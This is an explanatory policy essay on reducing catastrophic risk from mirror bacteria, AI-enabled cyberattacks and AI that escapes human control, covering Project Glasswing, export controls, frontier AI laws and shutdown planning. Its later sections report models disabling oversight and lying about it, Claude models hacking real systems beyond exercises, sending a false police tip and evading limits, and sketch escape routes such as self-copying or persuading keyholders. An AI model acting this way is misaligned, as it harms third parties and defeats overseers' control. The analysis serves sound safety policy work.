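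The case for a narrow ban doesn't require much certainty that mirror bacteria would cause a catastrophe. Suppose, hypothetically, that they would bring $100 billion in benefits unobtainable any other way, while a catastrophe would kill a billion people. Even at $1 million per life, a tenth of what American agencies assume, the loss would be $1,000 trillion. The expected loss from making the bacteria would then exceed the benefits if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 10,000. This kind of calculation could justify banning almost anything if an imagined disaster were enough, so it needs a plausible mechanism. Mirror bacteria have one, and experiments support several of its steps.

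Rival countries would also have to refrain from making mirror life. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States work with China on shared risk assessments and promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. If the warning is right, the United States would give up little military advantage by making that promise, since a weapon that spread through ecosystems would also threaten the country that released it. Kalra and colleagues prefer openness to secrecy because the materials and skills are available in many countries.

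These conditions may become less favourable. Once companies earn money from technologies close to mirror life, they will have a reason to oppose limits on them, as the oil companies did in Groningen.

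## AI-enabled cyberattacks

Restricting dangerous AI models for even a few months can be useful if programmers use the time to repair flawed software. The AI company Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it gave organisations that maintain important software access to a model that was unusually good at hacking but withheld it from the public. Vulnerability to mirror bacteria could not be repaired in the same way, because nobody could redesign the immune systems of every animal and plant before a release.

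Security specialists use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw that an attacker could exploit. In disaster policy, the term is broader and would also include a lack of backups, outdated equipment and too few trained staff.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April as a general-purpose model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill in programming and reasoning, so developers cannot easily leave them out of a model meant to program well.

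About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access to the model so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. In June it admitted about 150 more members, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls the arrangement "differential access". It addressed the hazard at its source by restricting who could use the model, and reduced vulnerability by giving defenders time to repair their software.

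### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain it.

| Flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | |
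|---|---|
| Found by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The number of fixes is low partly because the count was made early, since people who find a flaw usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing it.

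Progress was still slow by late summer. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings about five months into the project, of which fewer than 10 per cent had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's detailed list showed 202 as fixed, while its summary page showed 421, up from 97 on 22 May according to a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026). Even by the higher count, maintainers were patching only about 100 flaws a month. Anthropic expected people to confirm nearly 3,900 of the open-source flaws as high or critical severity, and patching those at the same pace would take more than three years.

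The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Garrity, who works for a security company, compared the model's and the maintainers' severity ratings of the same flaws. The model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. Companies can patch code they own much faster. Anthropic's business customers used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

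### How exceptional the model was

Withholding a model protects people only if the model would give attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). The British government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

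The advance in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, though Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. The case for restricting access therefore rests mainly on the model's skill at exploiting flaws. Defenders outside the project could already find many of the flaws in their own software with models on general sale.

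### General release and a government ban

On 9 June, 63 days after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate software checks each request and passes those about cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Vetted defenders could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and found none, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

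The release came before the usual 90 days had passed for any flaw reported after the April announcement. Many systems were still unpatched, so public safety depended on the new safeguards.

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's tests showed that many weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained an additional safeguard that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new safeguard also blocks more harmless programming requests, including some from people trying to fix their own code.

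The order took effect immediately because one American company controlled access to both models. No government could enforce such an order on a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

### Why the advantage is temporary

Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports an AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. On that estimate, an open-weight equivalent of a model announced in April 2026 would appear between August and November. Open-weight models may take longer to match Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, because it was ahead of the trend in that skill and the Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed American models by a wide margin.

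In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why such gaps close. Building the best model costs more every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing centre at first may run on a powerful laptop a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

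### Training a model without hacking material

Checks on users' requests offer little protection once a model's weights are public. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, instead removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) says the decision came amid growing fears that AI could make hacking much more common.

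The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The filtering could reduce success in long attacks by more than it reduced the scores. If an attack required five independent tasks in a row, and the scores were the chances of completing each one, the chance of completing all five would fall from 61 to 35 per cent. But an attacker whose first attempt fails can often try again with little effort.

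Removing training data is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because a user cannot restore the missing knowledge simply by removing the refusals, although a skilled user could train the model further. The measure also depends on each developer choosing to adopt it. A single competitor that publishes an equally capable model without such filtering would cancel most of the benefit.

### Adaptation buffers

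Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the staff of power and water companies, build the new abilities into security software, and plan how to restore services after a major attack.

Developers can allow more time to prepare for dangerous AI abilities by delaying wide release, and researchers can do so by forecasting those abilities sooner. Toner supports limited delays for this purpose but opposes indefinite efforts to stop an ability from spreading.

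Her proposal works only if defenders can finish their most important repairs before the buffer ends. She acknowledges that it may fail if AI advances very fast, if several new threats arrive together, or if infrastructure companies are too slow to change. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and doubts that adaptation would work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

### How quickly patches reach users

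Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reports that the median time attackers took to exploit a flaw after its publication fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Even a patch written in two weeks may come too late for some users, because they still have to install it and half of the exploitation came sooner than the median. Publishing a technical demonstration of a flaw shortens the time further. In one security company's data, 88 per cent of the exploitation that used such demonstrations happened within 48 hours.

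The number of software flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than twice the total for 2025. The records do not show which of them AI found. The number that most urgently need patching has not grown much, but a hospital with a small IT department still has to work out which of the 100,000 affect it.

Large organisations can pay to patch software flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. But Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who generally favour resilience, list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that remain poorly defended. Experienced security executives told CyberScoop in March that most organisations were unprepared (Otto, 2026, *Security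 leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*).

Even a careful organisation may install a patch late. If it uses 200 programs that each need an urgent patch, and has a 99 per cent chance of installing each one on time, the chance that at least one will be late is 87 per cent. Defences that do not depend on a particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, are therefore valuable.

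Patching software in a hurry can also cause failures. Within six days in November, Microsoft's office software failed for almost a day, American aviation authorities grounded all flights for more than four hours, and customers of two large banks lost access to their money. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that hurried patching may be breaking systems. The evidence for this is mixed. Microsoft traced its failure to a bug in a July update, but the transport secretary blamed the grounding on a contractor who was replacing copper wiring. No company or agency called any of the failures an attack.

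### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Patching is only one way to adapt. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) argue that measures to change what AI systems can do need to be complemented by measures to change how society copes with them. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account of their framework, uses fraudulent emails to illustrate three kinds of adaptation: avoiding harmful use, defending against its initial harm and remedying what follows. The table adds an attack on a hospital as a second example and suggests a measure of each kind.

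| | Fraudulent emails written by AI | Attack on a hospital's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Change what the AI can do | Train models to refuse to write them | Restrict models that are good at exploiting flaws |
| Avoid harmful use | Prosecute the senders | Close suspected attackers' accounts |
| Defend against the initial harm | Filter emails and confirm large payments by phone | Install patches and keep critical equipment on a separate network |
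| Remedy later harm | Refund the victims | Restore backups and move patients elsewhere |

"Adaptation" in this framework is wider than vulnerability reduction because it includes closing attackers' accounts, which acts on the source of the hazard. The distinction matters for open-weight models because their developers have no accounts to close, whereas defence and remedy work whichever model the attacker used.

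### Measuring how prepared a country is

AI companies usually test what a model can do before they release it, which is a way of assessing the hazard. The same model could do much more damage in a country with old software and few security staff. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, borrow concepts from disaster research to assess this side of the risk. They sort indicators into three groups:

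- Vulnerability, which they define much as UNDRR does, covers conditions such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity covers what a country can use during and just after an attack, such as incident response teams. It also includes how quickly people install patches.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security specialists and requiring safer software design.

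A trial with public data on Australia suggested that government bodies could follow good security practice more closely. It also showed that preparation is hard to measure. Gandhi and colleagues found no cybersecurity index with usable details, and without an agreed standard of adequate preparation they could not easily judge whether Australia's results were good enough. They did not attempt a total score. Some of the suggested indicators are also weak. For example, the number of people using GitHub, a website for sharing code, is a poor measure of how many can defend a power station.

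The framework could still help decide how long to restrict a model. If a developer knew how many hospitals in each country had installed the most important patches, it could judge whether a delay was achieving anything. Project Glasswing's published figures cover the patches that maintainers have written, but not how many users have installed them.

### The dispute over restricting access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed resilience as a main defence against AI misuse in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and developed the argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that restricting access is brittle because it depends on one barrier, which a cheaper training method could break. Nuclear controls can focus on enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable material. To keep a capability scarce for years, governments would have to control open-weight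 models and eventually much AI research, which would burden people who had done nothing wrong.

They point out that for years automated tools have found flaws faster than people can. Anyone could download those tools, and defenders made them a standard part of their work. The US government restricted encryption software in the 1990s but later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

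The older tools are an imperfect precedent, because they mainly found flaws, while Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had a large advantage for a time in the early internet, and that something similar could happen with AI.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Toner criticises, want lasting controls to track advanced chips, guard model weights against theft and require safeguards on AI models. Supporters of restrictions can point to Project Glasswing's patching record as evidence that building resilience takes too long. Some harms are also irreversible. Restoring a hospital's records from a backup would not bring back a patient who died while its equipment was down, and AI help with biological weapons could lead to a pandemic.

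Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience is neglected because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which they believe the US government manages badly. The June export controls required only one order, so governments have a reason to use restrictions in the short run. But a restriction becomes harder to enforce as more developers acquire the same capability, whereas no attacker can exploit a flaw once it has been properly repaired.

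The two sides disagree less about short delays than about permanent controls. Toner supports limited delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help for a time. For cyberattacks, a delay of several months is worthwhile if defenders use it. Much of Anthropic's initial funding went towards finding flaws. It offered up to $100 million in credits, but only $4 million to open-source organisations, whose volunteers had the largest known backlog of repairs. Paying more people to check reports, write patches and help small hospitals install them would make the next delay more useful. Developers should also set an end date for each delay, because once an open-weight model can do the same things, withholding the original mostly inconveniences defenders.

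## Advanced AI that escapes human control

Adaptation buffers help against people who use AI as a weapon. If an AI system itself worked against people, it might adjust to each repair as they made it, and they might never finish. Researchers call the severe form of this "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues defines as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Nothing like that has happened so far.

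An AI system would escape human control only if it had the ability to undermine that control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. A system that ran a power grid could do a great deal of damage, while a customer service chatbot with no access to other computers could do little, even if it were both able and inclined to undermine control.

Developers reward an AI model for good results during training rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent passed it by and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A capable misaligned system might resist a shutdown because it could not reach its goal while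 switched off.

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to escape human control. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Would every defence fail?

People who would rely on prevention alone argue that a capable system could foresee any plan to stop it. It could copy itself to other computers, so switching off the original would not stop it, and it could act faster than governments can decide. If people lost control permanently, they could not learn from the mistake and try again. In the three-layer model, response and resilience would then be almost useless.

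A defence can work even if an AI system foresees it. Cryptographers, for example, routinely assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) draws on research at RAND to propose defences of this kind, based on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system could not remove. Robots could need regular cryptographic permission from people to keep working, and power stations could have a manual shutdown that is not connected to any network. These defences also have weaknesses. Most cryptography relies on problems that have no known fast solution, though nobody has proved that none exists, and an AI system might persuade the people who hold the keys to help it.

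The evidence on whether AI models can copy themselves is mixed. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that models could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks. Models have improved greatly since then, so that finding is a poor guide to their current abilities. Hardware is a more lasting obstacle. The largest models need specialised chips that few buildings contain, so authorities would have fewer places to search, though smaller systems could run in many more places.

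Speed is a problem mainly for defences that depend on a human decision. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a measurement such as temperature leaves its safe range. Engineers could build similar circuit breakers for AI systems, but they would first need a way to measure how far a system has slipped out of control, and nobody has agreed on one.

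The claim that there would be no second attempt is true, by definition, of any permanent loss. It is not evidence of how likely such a loss is, or of whether smaller failures would come first.

The obstacles to defence would also tend to occur together. If a system's foresight, copying and speed each had a 70 per cent chance of defeating the defences against them, and these chances were independent, all three would succeed 34 per cent of the time. But a system that is good at one is probably good at the others, so the figure would be between 34 and 70 per cent. The argument is therefore strong when applied to a system far more capable than its opponents, but much weaker when applied to the first system that escapes, which may be clumsy.

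### What models have done so far

The first evidence came from laboratory experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Such experiments encourage the behaviour they test for, but in 2026 developers and testers reported related problems on real computers.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. Anthropic notes that the models kept working on the assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence or coordinated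 with other agents.

The mistake does not fully explain the model's behaviour. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions. A similar incident occurred in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent) and affected real people and organisations. The model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so this rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

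Milder incidents occurred outside hacking exercises. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got past restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide, and that the White House told AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

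People could still switch the models off, so none of this was loss of control. But the incidents suggest that capable models sometimes cross boundaries while pursuing an assigned goal, and that people can be slow to notice. One of the four hacking cases dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on how well Claude judges behaviour like its own.

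Anthropic considers the behaviour in the four hacking cases unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for current models, but it is the developer's own judgement and cannot cover future ones.

### Testing and company thresholds

Testing before release is the most widely used control at the source. Developers check whether a model can help with weapons, hack, deceive or copy itself, and some let government institutes test it too. The EU AI Act requires such testing for the largest models, while developers elsewhere mostly do it by choice.

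Tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks would have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, yet a million users giving it one task each would between them see it about 100 times. Bengio and colleagues add that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Checking a model at release is also late, because companies use new models internally first, and some of the incidents in Anthropic's October report happened during internal use.

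Companies use capability thresholds to decide how to respond to test results. A company names an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Companies can also add safeguards before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

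In most places, only the company itself enforces its thresholds, and a company that falls behind its competitors has a reason to move them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. Thresholds for loss of control are also harder to write than those for weapons. Nobody has established which combination of abilities would be enough for an AI to escape control, so two companies could draw opposite conclusions from the same test results.

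### Three laws on frontier AI

Legislators have begun to make some of these promises legally binding. The EU's law applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the two American laws apply to "frontier models".

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed to include any whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California, after amendments |
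| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Enforcer | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
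| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in late 2026 | Duties since August 2025; the Commission has been able to fine since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. The European law comes closest to controlling the hazard at its source, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. Such an order would not stop the company from running the model in the United States. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks they must assess.

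The American laws mainly produce information. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which addresses a gap left by testing before release. But its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Most of the 2026 incidents would probably not have qualified, although a regulator would want early warnings of that kind.

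The fines are small too. California's maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and it is trivial for the largest developers. A developer may rewrite its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Congress could also override the state laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

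### Limits on computing power

Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can design or make. Governments could therefore require a licence for large clusters, or forbid any training run above a certain size. Inspectors could count the chips, much as they track enriched uranium.

No government imposes such a ceiling. The Commerce Department enforces U.S. restrictions on exports of advanced chips, but these are meant to slow rivals, not American developers. The thresholds in the three laws trigger duties but do not limit anything.

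Toner's point about falling costs also applies to a fixed ceiling. Suppose that each year developers needed only a third of the previous year's computing power to reach a given level of ability. After three years, a training run just under the limit would produce a model that had once required 27 times the limit. Regulators could keep lowering the ceiling, but each reduction would affect more universities and ordinary businesses. Smuggled chips and new factories outside the agreement would weaken the ceiling further. A ceiling could give researchers several years, and its value would depend on how they used that time.

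### Proposals to pause

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did. The idea has since gained support inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to create tools for slowing automated AI development. It says no such tools exist yet.

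On 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed slower AI development within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that they had yet to agree on what "slow" means. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, but Congress has not passed such a law. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have paused some training and delayed some releases, but that neither is stopping development.

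Nobody can enforce the endorsements, and competition could easily undo them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argues that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and he challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, chiefly China.

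America's lead over China may be short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) estimates that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If this gap is a fair measure of the lead, the United States could slow down without China for at most a year before losing it. A longer pause would need a treaty and a way to check compliance. Chinese leaders would have as much to fear from an uncontrollable system as American leaders would, so agreement may be possible, but neither side has offered terms.

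### The case for resilience

Every control at the source can fail, and people who work on these controls increasingly plan for failure. The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its 2025 edition covered risk assessment, safer development and control after deployment. The 2026 edition added societal resilience because a growing number of incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough. In that edition, Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This supports enforcing rules at the source as much as it supports preparing society.

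The *International AI Safety Report* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Response plans for cyberattacks are fairly mature, but there is little evidence on how most other measures would perform against AI. Failures in one sector can also undermine preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened relatively quickly, but road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work, which delayed flights. Spending is also small. The AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems total up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024.

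Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as AI agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, from incidents in which a system works against people. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset. For adversarial systems, he recommends steps that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have checked that the danger is over. In both cases, the response increases with the severity of the event.

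| Severity | Accident | Adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no serious disruption to infrastructure | Automatic off switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| Class 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns and separation of national networks | Network shutdowns and cutting off computing power |
| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and industrial production despite catastrophic damage |

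If an AI system left dormant copies behind when it was stopped, it could return as soon as networks came back, so officials would have to eliminate the threat before restoring services. The longer that took, the more people would suffer from the shutdown. Class 2 measures could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

This is where Gruetzemacher sees the main value of preparation. Leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that may kill large numbers of their own citizens. A leader who considered only lives would go ahead if:

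chance that the danger is real × deaths the shutdown would prevent > deaths the shutdown would cause

Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people, and a long power shutdown would certainly stop it but kill 100 million. The shutdown would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were above 10 per cent. If food stores and backup power reduced the shutdown's toll to 10 million, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent. A leader could then act on weaker evidence, and therefore sooner, giving the AI system less time to spread.

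Reducing society's vulnerability to an AI shutdown makes it easier to control the hazard at its source. The Netherlands lacked such preparation in Groningen, where a replacement gas supply would have made it easier to cut production. A small AI shutdown has already happened. B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026) reports that a June order led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers. Those customers could switch to other models. If hospitals and utilities come to depend on AI without keeping staff who can work without it, the next order will be harder to give.

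At a threshold of 1 per cent, 99 out of 100 alarms would be false, and acting on each one would still kill 10 million people. No government could do that more than once, if at all. Preparation is therefore most useful for smaller measures, such as isolating one data centre or separating networks for a few hours, which officials could take early and reverse after a mistake. Governments might also abuse a switch for the internet, which some already turn off during protests.

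Gruetzemacher hopes that credible shutdown plans would deter a system from attempting a takeover. This is speculative, and he notes that a system about to be replaced might take greater risks. His framework also leaves out how to detect and verify an incident and how countries would coordinate. The January hacking case went unnoticed for about seven months, which suggests that detection is the largest of these gaps, since nobody can use a shutdown plan until they know about the incident.

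Even so, governments could begin much of this work now. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings. Food reserves and backup power would also help after a solar storm or a war, so the money would not be wasted even if AI never escaped control.

### Halt development or correct mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think such preparations would be futile. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what a superhuman system would want. In their view, almost any goal would give it a use for the energy and materials that people need to live. They expect it to win any conflict with humans, and they see no way to practise controlling it, because methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first one able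 to overpower humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt work on advanced AI. Countries would monitor anyone who held more than a handful of the most advanced chips, and would be prepared to destroy an illegal data centre by force. The treaty would need the support of every major power and would have to last until researchers solved the problem, which could take decades. A country that suspected another of cheating might also start a war by mistake. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the treaty is worth these difficulties and risks. Their confidence depends on the AI system being far more capable than every defender, which is the case where the argument against defence is strongest.

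Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the leading advocates of resilience against AI misuse, expect AI to spread more slowly through society and its failures to be easier to correct. In their view, people would find and fix faults in weak systems before relying on stronger ones, much as chemical engineers learned from near misses. The 2026 incidents partly fit that pattern, since they did little damage and the testers changed their procedures. The AI Security Institute, for example, no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

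But learning from small failures requires noticing them, which is harder if models behave differently when they recognise a test. It also requires time between generations of models, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fear that automated research will shorten that time. A government that expects gradual progress therefore still has a reason to prepare a way to slow it down, in case that expectation is wrong.

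Pausing the development of advanced AI could also lead to deaths, because AI could speed up medical research and a pause would delay treatments that would have extended people's lives. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a five-year pause would lead to five million deaths. Extinction would kill the more than eight billion people now alive. Counting only them, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,600. Many researchers think the chance of extinction is far higher than that, but the calculation depends on how much a pause would reduce it. If the pause merely moved the work to less careful developers, it would still lead to five million deaths and could make extinction more likely.

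## Which institutions can act on the source

Pausing AI development, banning mirror bacteria and limiting gas extraction all require someone with the authority to order them. Disaster agencies rarely have that authority. It usually belongs to regulators, research funders and economic ministries, whose staff may not have read the Sendai Framework.

### What disaster agencies can and cannot do

UNDRR collects data, publishes guidance, helps governments write plans and brings officials together with researchers. Its *Global Risk Dialogue*, for example, included an online session on governing hazards that could escalate worldwide. But UNDRR cannot license a laboratory, inspect a factory or stop a company from training an AI model.

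Most countries have a national strategy for disaster risk reduction. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2024), 129 had one in 2023, up from 57 in 2015, and 160 had reported on the framework's targets by March 2024. Average disaster deaths fell from 1.62 per 100,000 people in 2005–2014 to 0.82 in 2014–2023, but the number of people affected rose by two-thirds.

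The death rate must leave out most COVID-19 deaths, because the seven million that countries attributed to the disease would alone add almost 9 per 100,000 a year over a decade. Governments could therefore report their best results on the field's main measure just after the worst pandemic in a century.

National disaster agencies have more power than UNDRR, but mostly over people in danger. Depending on the country, they can order evacuations, send rescuers and issue warnings. A few also control hazards at the source. Norway's civil protection directorate inspects plants that store dangerous chemicals, because in 2003 the government merged its civil defence directorate with the one for fire and electrical safety.

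In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review commissioned by UNDRR and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) find that governments usually deal with extreme risks one hazard at a time. The resulting institutions have very different powers.

| Institution | What it can do about a source | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UNDRR | Study it and advise governments | Governments can ignore the advice |
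| World Health Organization | Declare an international emergency once a disease is spreading | Its emergency recommendations are not binding |
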